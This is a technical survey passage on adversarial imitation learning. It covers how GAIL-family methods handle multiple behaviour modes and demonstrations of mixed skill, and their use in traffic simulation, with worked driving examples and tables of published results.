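InfoGAIL, Ess-InfoGAIL and Triple-GAIL all need the number of modes in advance. Choosing more codes than modes can partly compensate for unequal groups. With ten equally likely codes, a policy could match a 90/10 split by passing on the left under nine codes and on the right under one. But the mutual information would be only 0.325 nats out of a possible 2.30, so the code reward would encourage the policy to behave differently under each of the nine left-hand codes. Hausman and colleagues present it as an advantage that behaviour becomes more varied with more code values, but this is a risk for faithful imitation.

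Some inverse reinforcement learning methods infer the number of groups. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses tools from the Dirichlet process, a model that always leaves some probability for a new group. In its standard form, after n recordings, the next one joins an existing group of size n_k with probability n_k/(n + α) and starts a new group with probability α/(n + α), before any adjustment for how well it fits. After 90 left-hand and 10 right-hand passes, with α = 1, these probabilities are 89% for the left, 10% for the right and 1% for a new group. The shares follow from the data, but someone still has to choose α, and a larger value produces more groups.

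Automatic methods can find modes that people miss. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Discrete-Time Gaussian Process Mixtures for Robot Policy Learning* (2025), the researchers expected two modes in a task where a robot turns a tap, one for each valve. Their method found four, because the robot could also approach the valves in different ways. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) defends choosing the number of modes by hand, because it lets researchers decide how fine a distinction to study. Both views are reasonable, since drivers can differ both in which side of the lorry they choose and in their exact distance from it, and these differences are equally real.

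The settings of an automatic method can also exclude a minority. *ElevateHead* (2026), which doesn't use adversarial training, groups recorded paths using a statistical criterion that rewards a better fit and penalizes extra groups. The minimum is two groups, so the method can't return just one. A related step, which identifies points where demonstrators choose between actions, ignores any cluster with less than 2.5% of the local data.

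The robot-dog method of Fu, Dong and colleagues appears to be the only adversarial imitation method since 2025 that learns each mode's share, and it fixes the number of modes at five. No adversarial method from 2025 or 2026 seems to learn that number. A developer could cluster the recordings first and give InfoGAIL the resulting number and shares. But unless the cluster labels also guided training, InfoGAIL might still use its codes to divide the recordings into different groups of the same sizes.

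## Novices among the experts: demonstrations of mixed skill

Reproducing every group of demonstrators in its true proportion is the wrong aim if some of them drive badly. Suppose an examiner scores every recorded drive out of 100. A quarter of the drives come from experts and score 100, and the rest come from novices and score 40. All the drives are equally long. If the score adds up points for single moments, a policy that matches the demonstrators' occupancy measure also matches their average score, as at the two junctions. A perfect match therefore scores

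0.25 · 100 + 0.75 · 40 = 55

This is GAIL's target, and more recordings from the same people won't raise it. Equal lengths matter because the discriminator compares individual state-action pairs rather than whole drives. If the novices took twice as long, they would supply six-sevenths of the pairs instead of three-quarters, and the target would move closer to their driving.

### Why a different divergence doesn't help

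The table compares three policies, assuming that experts and novices never produce the same state-action pair.

| Policy | Score | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches all the demonstrators | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitates only the novices | 40 | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Imitates only the experts | 100 | 0.380 | 1.386 |

A mode-covering learner scores 55. A mode-seeking learner that can't cover both groups imitates the larger one, the novices, and scores 40. Ke and colleagues recommended reverse KL for tasks in which any one mode is good enough, but the novices' mode is not good enough here. Both divergences measure how closely a learner matches the pool, which is mostly novice driving, so the best driver in the table is rated the poorest match.

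Most remedies therefore keep the divergence and change the target. They give each demonstrated pair a weight β(s,a), with an average of 1:

ρ_target(s,a) = β(s,a) ρ_E(s,a)

Weighting the experts' pairs by 4 and the novices' by 0 would leave only expert driving to imitate. Such weights are hard to find when nobody has recorded who is an expert, and the methods for finding them differ mainly in the extra information they use.

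### Confidence scores for some of the demonstrations

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, rely on annotators who score part of the data. The score, or confidence, r(s,a) is the probability that a pair came from an optimal demonstrator. If η is the average confidence, Bayes' rule gives the optimal demonstrators' occupancy measure:

ρ_opt(s,a) = r(s,a) ρ_E(s,a) / η

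Their method 2IWIL has two stages. It first trains a network on the scored pairs to predict r for the others. It then trains GAIL with the weight r/η on each demonstrated pair, so the discriminator maximises

E_demo[(r(s,a)/η) log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))]

With perfect confidences in the driving example, η is 0.25 and the experts' weight is 4. If the network instead assigns a confidence of 0.8 to expert pairs and 0.2 to novice pairs, the experts make up 57% of the weighted data and a perfect match scores 74.

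Their other method, IC-GAIL, combines the two stages in one comparison. It adds the low-confidence demonstrations to the learner's own pairs and trains the learner until the blend matches the whole pool:

η ρ_π + (1 − η) ρ_non = ρ_E

where ρ_non is the occupancy measure of the non-optimal demonstrators. If the novices' recordings already fill three-quarters of the blend, the learner has to supply the expert quarter. This requires a good estimate of η. If the annotators put it at 0.5, the learner has to fill half the blend, ends up driving like a novice half the time and scores 70.

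Annotators may also disagree. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) points out that a careful annotator may score a demonstration lower than an optimistic annotator would. Halving every score would do no harm, because dividing by η cancels the factor. But if a strict annotator scored the motorway drives and a lenient one scored the town drives, the learner would give town driving too much weight.

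### Learning the weights from a few rankings

It is easier to say which of two drives was better than to put a number on either. CAIL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs only rankings of a few runs. It builds on AIRL, whose discriminator contains a learned reward function, and trains that discriminator to minimise

−E_{βρ_E}[log D(s,a)] − E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))]

The first average is over the weighted demonstrations. A second loss tests the weights by checking whether the learned reward puts the ranked runs in the right order. If R is the total learned reward of a run, each pair of ranked runs contributes

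max(0, R(worse run) − R(better run))

apart from a slight smoothing near zero. If the better run totals 3 and the worse run 5, the loss is 2. If the totals are the other way round, it is zero. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a trial training step with the current weights.
2. Calculate the ranking loss after this step.
3. Change the weights in the direction that would have made the ranking loss smaller.
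4. Undo the trial step and take a real one with the new weights.

If the novices' recordings cause the reward function to score a bad drive higher than a good one, the method lowers the weights of those recordings. Since every state-action pair has its own weight, the method can also keep the good parts of a drive that went wrong later.

For two simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues took a fifth of the demonstrations from a fully trained policy and a fifth from each of four earlier stages of its training, some of them worse than random. For two robot arms that had to carry a bottle past an obstacle, they wrote the demonstrations by hand, from nearly optimal paths to collisions. They ranked 5% of the runs in each task. Higher scores are better:

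| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −60.9 | 998 | −528 | −533 |
| AIRL | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237 | −598 |
| IC-GAIL | −55.4 | 1,526 | −350 | −550 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −121 | −52 |
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −63 | −34 |
| Reference policy | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35 | −31 |

CAIL did best on every task, but its lead over 2IWIL on Ant and on the simulated arm was not statistically significant. Much of its lead over GAIL on the simulated tasks comes from AIRL, which far outperforms GAIL there without any weights, so AIRL is the fairer comparison for CAIL.

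The comparison also puts 2IWIL and IC-GAIL at a disadvantage. Both need confidence scores, which Zhang and colleagues made up from the rankings, giving a score of 1 to the best run, 0 to the worst and evenly spaced values to the rest. These scores were probably wrong, because rankings don't show how much better one run is than the next. The results therefore show how the two methods perform with guessed confidences rather than the annotations they were designed for.

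CAIL needed few rankings. On Reacher, it scored −8.0 with two of 200 runs ranked and −7.8 with all of them ranked. It also did best on Ant after Zhang and colleagues removed the optimal demonstrations. In that test, AIRL's score rose and then fell. They attribute this to AIRL picking up some good actions early but eventually converging to the demonstrations' average return, which corresponds to 55 in the driving example.

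### Treating the demonstrations as unlabelled

GAIL gives every demonstrated pair the label 1, whether it came from an expert or a novice. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) drops this label. Its method, UID, needs no scores or rankings.

1. Assume that a share α of the demonstrations resembles what the learner does at the moment.
2. Use the learner's own runs as a stand-in for that share and subtract them from the pool.
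3. Train the discriminator to give high values to what remains and low values to the learner's runs.
4. Update the policy with GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), and repeat with the improved learner.

The discriminator maximises

min{0, E_demo[log D] − α E_π[log D]} + α E_π[log(1 − D)]

The first part, which contains the subtraction, estimates an average of log D. That average can't be positive, so taking the minimum with zero prevents estimation errors from making it positive.

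The idea is that a beginner's driving resembles the novices'. Subtracting it from the pool leaves mainly the experts, and the learner imitates them. The effect shows up in the ideal discriminator, which for a single pair is 1 − αρ_π/ρ_E, or zero where that would be negative. With α = 0.7, the rewards in the driving example are:

| The learner imitates | Reward for | GAIL | UID |
|---|---|---|---|
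| only novices | a novice's action | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| the whole pool | any demonstrated action | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| only experts | an expert's action | 0.22 | 0 |

A learner that drives like a novice earns almost nothing under UID, so it has a stronger incentive to change than under GAIL. But the last row shows that UID has the same final aim as GAIL. Once the learner drives only like the experts, expert actions earn nothing, and the reward pushes it back towards the novices. Wang and colleagues prove that their objective reaches its optimum only when the learner matches the whole pool, which again scores 55. They describe the method as learning from good demonstrations first and gradually covering the rest. Any advantage must therefore come from the path training takes and from when it stops.

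Wang and colleagues' main tests used the same proportions as the driving example, with equal amounts of data from one optimal policy and three worse ones. The worse policies either came from earlier in training or were the optimal policy with noise added to its actions. They combined UID with GAIL and with a Wasserstein version of it, and tested each combination on three simulated robots with both kinds of worse policy. UID raised the score in all twelve comparisons, by 8% to 52%. The gain over GAIL was statistically significant in four of six cases.

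They also varied the share of optimal data on the Ant robot from a half to a sixth. WGAIL, which derives its weights from GAIL's own discriminator, did best when half the data were optimal. When less than a quarter were optimal, WGAIL was no better than GAIL, but UID still outperformed GAIL. As the theory predicts, GAIL's discriminator accepted both good and bad demonstrations, whereas UID's distinguished between them but rejected more and more of the optimal ones as training went on.

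In the same tests, 2IWIL received confidences calculated from the true reward instead of guesses. Wang and colleagues report that it then performed only slightly worse than UID on two of the three robots. This supports the suspicion that guessed confidences worsened its results in the comparison with CAIL.

### Estimating how skilled each demonstrator is

None of these methods uses the fact that a dataset often records who made each demonstration. *Imitating the Imperfect* turns this into a source of information about skill. Its method, LEOS-IL, describes demonstrator i's data as a blend of optimal and suboptimal behaviour:

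ρ_i(s,a) = α_i ρ_opt(s,a) + (1 − α_i) ρ_sub(s,a)

The expertise level α_i is the share of the demonstrator's pairs that come from the optimal policy. (It is unrelated to the α in UID.) Suppose Anna's level is 0.8, Ben's is 0.2 and both recorded the same amount. If f is the probability that a given pair is optimal, the probability that it came from Anna is

0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)

A network that predicts who made each recording therefore also reveals f. A pair is optimal if the network assigns an 80% probability that it is Anna's, and suboptimal if that probability is only 20%.

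Since nobody knows the true levels, LEOS-IL estimates them together with f:

1. Give each demonstrator a random level between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train a scoring network f so that the formula above predicts who made each recording as well as possible.
3. Set each demonstrator's level to the share of their pairs with f above 0.5, and go back to step 2.
4. Stop after a fixed number of rounds. If the estimated levels are nearly identical, start again with new random values.

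The result can still be the wrong way round. If Anna's level were 0.2, Ben's 0.8, and every f became 1 − f, the probability that a pair is Anna's would be 0.2(1 − f) + 0.8f, the same as before. The recordings show that there are two kinds of behaviour and how much of each a demonstrator contributes, but not which kind is skilled. Choosing the more common kind would not help, because most of the data may be bad. LEOS-IL therefore has an expert check the labels of five state-action pairs and reverses all the labels if most of those five are wrong. In tests on the Ant robot, checking a single pair worked about as well, because more than nine in ten of the labels were consistent with one another.

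A policy then trains in the simulator on the reward −log(1 − f). The method keeps adjusting f during training, treating the policy's own behaviour as suboptimal and periodically reselecting the highest-scoring demonstrations.

The tests used six demonstrators with 5,000 pairs each. Their expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in the first four rows below. In the last four, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, so nine-tenths of the data were suboptimal.

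| Task | Demonstrations' average | GAIL | LEOS-IL | GAIL on the optimal data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, wide range | 4,016 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah, wide range | 9,989 | 3,036 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer, wide range | 191 | 77 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker, wide range | 3,097 | 949 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant, low skill | 1,816 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah, low skill | 5,222 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
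| Swimmer, low skill | 71 | 37 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker, low skill | 1,063 | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL at least doubled GAIL's score in every row and often came close to GAIL trained on the optimal data alone. GAIL never reached the demonstrations' average score, so a forecast that assumes a perfect match, like the score of 55, can be too optimistic. On HalfCheetah, GAIL did worse than the weaker of the two policies that supplied the data, possibly because it averaged between them.

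LEOS-IL's estimates were almost exact when the demonstrators' skill varied widely. When all the demonstrators were poor, it overrated them, and only 43% to 79% of the pairs it first labelled optimal were actually optimal. The later adjustments raised this share to at least 88%.

Besides the expert's answers, the method needs a setting for what share of the data to treat as optimal, and these experiments used the true share. In the low-skill Ant test, raising the setting from the correct 10% to 20% cut the score from 5,932 to 1,757. Setting it too low does less harm, so a low guess may work.

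The simulated demonstrators also fit the method's assumptions perfectly, because each one mixed pairs from the same two policies, one fully trained and one at an early stage of training. Six real novices would probably each make a different kind of mistake, and no single ρ_sub would describe them all.

Even a perfect scoring network doesn't guarantee that the learner keeps every skilled style. The paper's proof that the learner recovers the optimal policy needs an extra condition, which rules out policies that earn more reward by concentrating on a few high-scoring pairs. Without that condition, a learner could drop a style without losing reward, as it could with RED's fixed reward.

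### Weighting demonstrations by what the learner's body can do

A skilled demonstration is of little use to a robot that can't carry it out. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) deals with recordings of human hand movements, some of which are too fast or too steep for a four-legged robot with a gripper. It builds on GAIfO, a version of GAIL that compares pairs of successive states, as AMP does.

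Their method, EF-GAIfO, judges feasibility from the robot's own experience. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the transitions that the robot has made so far. It reconstructs familiar movements well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error e on a demonstrated transition indicates whether the robot has done anything similar. The error determines a weight:

w = (τ_high − e) / (τ_high − τ_low), limited to the range from 0 to 1

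With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, for example, an error of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.75. The discriminator then maximises

E_demo[w log D(s,s′)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,s′))]

The weights change as the robot learns. In a simple simulation where a point had to reach a goal, half the demonstrations were too fast for it to follow. Early in training, the average weight was 0.14 for the feasible demonstrations and 0.02 for the others. By the end, these averages had risen to 0.92 and 0.14. The point reached the goal in 90% of runs, compared with 15% with GAIfO.

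For the four-legged robot, a person recorded 30 demonstrations of reaching for an object and picking it up. With the object in random positions, the simulated robot succeeded in 86% of attempts when the weights were used and 35% when they were not. On the real robot, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts across four settings, while GAIfO and a version of WGAIL for state transitions each succeeded in 6.

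These are large gains, but EF-GAIfO gives a high weight to any movement the robot can copy, even a clumsy one. It also favours demonstrations that resemble what the learner already does, whereas UID discounts them. With a pool of novices and experts, EF-GAIfO could begin by favouring the novices, because an untrained robot's movements are more like theirs. Its tests don't show whether this would happen, because the demonstrations differed in whether the robot could follow them, not in the demonstrator's skill.

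### Simulated demonstrators and real people

In nearly all the skill experiments above, the bad demonstrations came from half-trained policies, added noise or a script. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) give a reason to doubt that such results carry over to human demonstrations. They trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices, such as the reward formula and the discriminator's architecture. Their ten tasks included opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, each with one set of demonstrations from a trained policy and another from a human operator.

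The source of the demonstrations affected both how well the methods performed and which design choices worked best. With demonstrations from trained policies, AIRL's reward performed best, provided that training corrected for differences in episode length. With human demonstrations, GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), was better. On the door task with human data, performance even improved when the discriminator received only states, without actions. Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are not a good proxy for human data, and that methods tested only on artificial data may perform poorly with human demonstrations.

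This is strong evidence that rankings of methods can change, although only two of the ten tasks used human data. The study didn't mix people of different skill, so it doesn't show whether CAIL or UID would keep their lead. It makes CAIL's results harder to extrapolate, because CAIL builds on AIRL, which lost its advantage with human demonstrations.

Later tests with human demonstrations are small. Wang and colleagues tried UID on ten recordings of human operators who controlled a robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. They counted only the three recordings with the highest total reward as optimal. UID did better than the four other methods they tested, including GAIL. The demonstrations did vary in quality, but ten recordings of one task can't show how well UID would work with demonstrations from a large group of people. Takebayashi and colleagues also used human recordings, but they deliberately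 included movements that are hard for the robot, so the recordings don't test skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* describes a 2023 method, Learning to Discern, for human demonstrations that vary in both style and quality, but doesn't include it in its experiments.

### A cautious driver with a novice's score

Confidence scores, rankings and expertise levels all place demonstrations on a single scale from bad to good. The scale makes sense if everyone wants the same thing. Suppose three people drive the same route. One examiner scores them on time, taking off 10 points for every minute over 20. Another scores them on comfort, taking off 10 points for each hard brake.

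| Driver | Minutes | Hard braking | Score for time | Score for comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and in a hurry | 20 | 6 | 100 | 40 |
| Skilled and cautious | 26 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Unskilled and in a hurry | 26 | 6 | 40 | 40 |

On the first examiner's scale, the cautious driver scores the same as the unskilled one, even though the cautious driver meant to take 26 minutes and the unskilled driver tried to be faster and failed. A method that learns its weights from this score would discard both. On the second examiner's scale, the cautious driver is the expert and the skilled fast driver scores like a novice.

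Published experiments conflict in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' Ant task, the goal is to move quickly along one axis, so a demonstration is bad if the robot walks slowly or in the wrong direction. In Vahabpour and colleagues' version, each of six walking directions counts as a mode, and the learner should keep them all.

LEOS-IL would be particularly prone to this mistake. Its scoring network recognises skill by detecting kinds of behaviour that some demonstrators show more than others, and it would detect two such kinds if half the drivers braked early and half braked late. Because LEOS-IL starts again whenever the estimated expertise levels are nearly equal, it can't rate all the drivers as equally skilled. The expert's answer then determines every driver's rating. An expert in a hurry would call early braking wrong, giving the cautious drivers expertise levels close to zero, while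 a cautious expert would reverse the result. CAIL has a similar weakness, since its weights may depend on the ranking of just two runs.

Feasibility weights avoid this error because a robot can usually drive both slowly and fast, but they can't identify the unskilled driver either.

Comparing people only with others who have the same aim would separate the cautious driver from the unskilled one. This requires asking the drivers what they wanted or inferring it from how they drive, and their aims may not be clear from the recordings. Scoring time and comfort separately helps in some cases. The unskilled driver in the table is no better than either of the others on time or comfort, so no weighting of the two would make that driver the best. But a cautious novice who takes 30 minutes and brakes hard twice is more comfortable to ride with than the skilled driver in a hurry. Whether that novice's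 driving belongs in the target depends on whose aims count, and this can't be decided by checking whether the average score rises, because discarding the cautious drivers raises it too.

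## Traffic simulation: reproducing a population of drivers

A company that tests an automated car in simulation needs to simulate clumsy drivers as well as skilled ones, because the car will meet both on the road. A robot may need only one good way of doing its job, but a traffic simulator that learned only one way of driving would fill the roads with copies of the same driver. The test results could then be badly wrong, even if that driver were perfectly realistic.

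Suppose the automated car merges in front of other drivers. Out of every 1,000 merges, 1 ends in a collision when the other driver is attentive, and 20 do when that driver is inattentive. If 5% of drivers are inattentive, the true rate is 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 20 = 1.95 collisions per 1,000 merges. A simulator that has dropped the inattentive drivers gives a rate of 1, about half the true rate. One that includes both groups in equal shares gives 10.5, more than five times the true rate.

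### Measuring the mix

In *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Igl, Shah and colleagues (2023) distinguish three standards for simulated driving. It is realistic if each run could have come from the data. It has coverage if every kind of recorded behaviour occurs, and it is distributionally realistic if each kind also occurs as often as it does in the data.

Collision rates and time spent off the road are rough tests of realism. Minimum average displacement error (minADE) is a common test of coverage. Researchers simulate each recorded scene several times, keep the run closest to the recording and measure the average distance in metres between the simulated and recorded positions.

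A low minADE doesn't show that the proportions are right. Suppose 10% of drivers turn off at a junction and researchers simulate each scene 16 times. A simulator with the correct share produces no turn in 0.9¹⁶ = 19% of scenes, so it misses about a fifth of the recorded turns. A simulator in which drivers turn off in half the runs almost always has at least one run that matches what the recorded driver did, so it tends to get the better score.

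*Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the curvature JSD, which measures how sharply the road bends on the branch each car takes at a junction and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the simulated and recorded distributions. The 2023 paper adds a progress JSD, which compares how far cars end up from their starting points and reflects driving style more than choice of route.

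### Inferring the code from the driver's last few seconds

Traffic simulations often start each car at its position and speed in a recorded scene. InfoGAIL draws its latent code without regard to that scene, so a car that starts at high speed close behind another may get the code for cautious driving. Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, remove this mismatch with Burn-InfoGAIL.

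The demonstrator first controls the car for a period called the burn-in. The network Q, which predicts codes from behaviour, assigns a code to each state-action pair in the burn-in. The policy then takes over from where the demonstrator stopped, using the most frequent of these codes for the rest of the run.

This creates a new way to fail. Q now supplies the codes that it must later predict, so it can achieve perfect accuracy by giving every driver the same one. Kuefler and Kochenderfer therefore train Q to maximise

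−C + λ H(average of Q(c|burn-in))

where C is the error in predicting the starting code from the policy's driving. The entropy H is highest when Q uses all the codes equally often across drivers. With λ at zero, Q did assign a single code to everyone. With λ = 500, it used the codes much more evenly, and they began to correspond to real differences between drivers.

The demonstrators were programs that followed hand-written rules on a simulated oval track. They came in four styles:

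| Style | Speed | Gap to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | high | small |
| Speeder | high | large |
| Tailgating | low | small |
| Passive | low | large |

Each of the 960 training recordings lasted five seconds. Kuefler and Kochenderfer used adjusted mutual information to measure how well the codes matched driving styles. A score of 0 means they match no better than chance, and 1 means they match perfectly. Burn-InfoGAIL scored 0.38 on new recordings, compared with 0.16 for InfoGAIL and 0.24 for clustering with an autoencoder. A classifier trained on the true labels scored 0.95, so the recordings contained far more information about style than the three methods extracted without labels.

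In 30-second drives, Burn-InfoGAIL stayed closest to the demonstrators' speed and position for the longest time. GAIL kept to the driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards an average. Kuefler and Kochenderfer attribute this drift to GAIL's mode-seeking nature, but a mode-seeking learner should settle on one style instead of averaging several. A more likely cause is that GAIL's policy had no code or other memory, so once traffic had changed the car's speed, the policy had little information about how that driver usually drove.

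None of the methods produced safe driving. Burn-InfoGAIL's cars spent 7.4% of the time off the road and 6.1% in collision, while the demonstrators almost never left the road or collided. InfoGAIL's cars spent less time off the road (3.3%), but they spent 9.9% of the time in collision and 12.6% driving backwards.

The entropy term also assumes that all styles are equally common. If they aren't, a minority style could end up without its own code, as can happen with InfoGAIL's equal shares. But the proportions of styles in the simulation would not necessarily be wrong, because each run continues a recorded drive.

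### Symphony: fixing the route before searching

Symphony, which Igl, Kim and colleagues developed at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, makes simulated driving more realistic by discarding bad runs while they are still under way:

1. Start several copies of a recorded scene. In most tests, the policy controls two cars and the others repeat their recorded movements.
2. Let the copies run for two seconds, with the discriminator scoring the controlled cars at every step.
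3. Rank the copies by each car's least realistic moment, added up over the cars.
4. Delete the worse half, duplicate the better half and continue.

This search can cause collapse by itself. Suppose two of four copies turn left and two turn right, and the right turns score slightly lower for realism because the policy performs them less well. The search deletes both right turns and duplicates both left turns. Because the search uses only the ranking of the scores, a tiny difference is enough to remove a whole mode.

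To prevent this, a separate network chooses a route at the start of each run, and the route stays the same in every copy. The network learns from recorded routes by maximum likelihood, without a discriminator. The search can then choose only between better and worse ways of driving the same route, so it can't change how often cars turn right.

Igl, Kim and colleagues tested the search and the routes on 1.1 million recorded segments from Waymo's cars. They added each to behaviour cloning and to MGAIL, a version of GAIL that uses a differentiable simulator to calculate how changing the policy would change the discriminator's output. The minADE here covers both controlled cars together, and lower values are better in every column.

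| Method | Runs with a collision | minADE | Curvature JSD (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 16.65% | 2.16 m | 2.82 |
| with routes | 17.25% | 2.01 m | 1.38 |
| with search | 1.84% | 2.07 m | 5.28 |
| with search and routes | 1.80% | 1.96 m | 1.24 |
| MGAIL | 5.34% | 3.95 m | 1.88 |
| with routes | 4.16% | 2.48 m | 1.55 |
| with search | 2.97% | 3.80 m | 4.14 |
| with search and routes | 2.40% | 2.73 m | 2.35 |

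The search cut behaviour cloning's collisions by nearly 90% but almost doubled its curvature JSD. A histogram showed that right turns had become too rare. minADE improved slightly, so it would not have revealed the collapse if used as the only measure of diversity. Adding routes corrected the collapse without bringing the collisions back.

The results on the smaller Waymo Open Motion Dataset are less favourable. Plain behaviour cloning had a curvature JSD of 1.32 and the full method had 2.82, so routes only partly undid the effect of the search. The researchers also used only collisions and off-road time to choose which checkpoint of each model to test, which may have favoured checkpoints with less variety.

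The best methods based on behaviour cloning did slightly better than the best based on MGAIL on nearly all measures. The discriminator still mattered to both, because the search used it to choose which runs to keep.

### When a code contains the traffic light

Routes don't capture how attentive or hurried a driver is. Other methods learn a more general code with an encoder, which receives a whole recorded trajectory, including what the driver did later. A new simulation has no recorded future to encode, so the program draws codes at random, with the same frequencies as in training. Igl, Shah and colleagues show that this random sampling can go wrong because the recorded trajectory also depends on events outside the driver's control.

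In a version of their example, a traffic light is red half the time. 98% of drivers obey it, and 2% do the opposite of what it requires. Two codes would allow a policy to reproduce every recording perfectly:

- An action code records whether the car went or stopped. The policy follows the code and ignores the light.
- An attention code records whether the driver obeyed the light. The policy needs both the code and the light to choose an action.

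In simulation, the action code is "go" in half the runs, whatever colour the light is, so half the cars that meet a red light drive through it, instead of 2%. With the attention code, the rate stays at 2%. The same fault can occur at a merge, where a code inferred from a car that pulled out may also record that the driver behind made room. In simulation, the car may then pull out even though nobody has slowed down.

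The mutual information between the light and the action is log 2 − H(0.02) = 0.595 nats in the recordings, but zero in simulation with the action code. Igl, Shah and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy reproduces the recordings perfectly but relies on the code for information about outside events, its actions in simulation depend less on the current state than the demonstrators' actions did.

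The proposed remedy, Robust Type Conditioning (RTC), includes randomly drawn codes in training. For part of each batch, the encoder supplies the codes, and the policy must reproduce the matching recordings while a discriminator scores the result. For the rest, the codes are random and have no matching recordings, so the policy learns from the discriminator alone.

With the action code, cars would drive through a red light in 25% of randomly coded runs but in only 1% of the recordings. The ideal D and the reward for doing so are then both 0.04, while stopping at a red light earns a reward of 1.09. The policy has no information about where its code came from, so it has to learn to use the light.

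The main test used 487,000 segments of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. All the methods below include MGAIL training, and the version of Symphony shown uses routes but no search.

| Method | Runs with a collision | minADE | Curvature JSD (thousandths) | Progress JSD (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGAIL | 5.39% | 1.34 m | 1.32 | 3.81 |
| Symphony's routes | 6.39% | 1.40 m | 0.97 | 6.44 |
| InfoGAIL, discrete code | 4.82% | 1.35 m | 0.77 | 4.01 |
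| Encoder without random codes | 35.08% | 1.12 m | 1.76 | 2.54 |
| RTC, discrete code | 4.21% | 1.12 m | 0.89 | 2.56 |
| RTC, continuous code | 4.23% | 1.15 m | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| Recorded drivers | 1.16% | – | – | – |

When the encoder was trained without random codes, its cars crashed in more than a third of runs, although its minADE and progress JSD were among the best. The cars moved about the right distances but didn't react properly to the traffic around them. The discriminator didn't prevent this because the codes in training always came from the recorded future, which made the cars' reactions seem appropriate.

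RTC kept the variety and reduced collisions to 4.2%, still more than three times the recorded rate. The curvature results are less certain. MGAIL averaged 1.32 over 20 training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.48, so the ranking of most methods on curvature could easily change. RTC with a continuous code was much more consistent, at 0.43 ± 0.06.

### Where adversarial methods stand in 2026

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* lists unstable training, mode collapse and difficulty with many cars among the weaknesses of adversarial imitation. The alternatives it reviews include diffusion models and self-play, which uses reinforcement learning to train simulated drivers among copies of themselves.

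Researchers usually compare traffic simulators on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC). As *ECoSim* (2026) describes it, a simulator produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The score depends on how probable the recorded driving is under those versions. It combines separate results for features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and leaving the road. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that collisions get extra weight.

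Many leading simulators are token-based. They divide motion into a vocabulary of short movements and predict each road user's next movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. Their basic training is behaviour cloning, but they are less prone to averaging because they give each movement its own probability. They are also less prone to switching because their input includes past movements.

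*DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial training to improve SMART, a token-based traffic model. In ordinary multi-agent GAIL, a car that drives well can still get a low reward when two of its neighbours collide, because the recordings rarely show such a scene. Twenty neighbours form 190 pairs, any of which could produce an irrelevant error. DecompGAIL scores each car only against the map and against each neighbour separately, giving nearby cars more weight. In the paper's tests, the ordinary discriminator's scores varied more as the number of neighbours grew, while DecompGAIL's stayed stable.

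Guo and colleagues report these results from the 2025 challenge. *RLFTSim* (2026) describes one of the competing methods, which uses the realism score as a reward.

| Model | Further training | Realism (higher is better) | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompGAIL | adversarial | 0.7864 | 1.42 m |
| SMART-R1 | reinforcement learning | 0.7858 | 1.29 m |
| RLFTSim | reinforcement learning on the realism score | 0.7857 | 1.33 m |
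| SMART with CLSFT | imitation in states the model reaches itself | 0.7846 | 1.31 m |
| SMART | none | 0.7814 | 1.39 m |

DecompGAIL came first, but by less than a thousandth of a point, and it had the worst minADE of the five. *AutoWorld* (2026) has since reported 0.7865 with imitation training alone, without a reward-based final stage. Adversarial training is therefore still competitive as a last step, where it added 0.005 to SMART's score. But these results are no reason to prefer it to other ways of refining a pretrained model, and they don't show that GAIL could do as well from scratch.

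In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), self-play scored 0.68 for realism without human data and 0.725 with a small amount. A version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving scored higher in the same tests, at 0.755, but collided more often, so a higher realism score doesn't guarantee safer driving.

Simulators that let a user choose the kind of driver also tend to score lower. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a score of 0.7145 for a model with adjustable latent codes and notes that most of the top-ranked models are non-controllable. The codes may not cause the gap, because most of it comes from collisions and leaving the road, which the paper links to errors that build up over the eight-second simulation.

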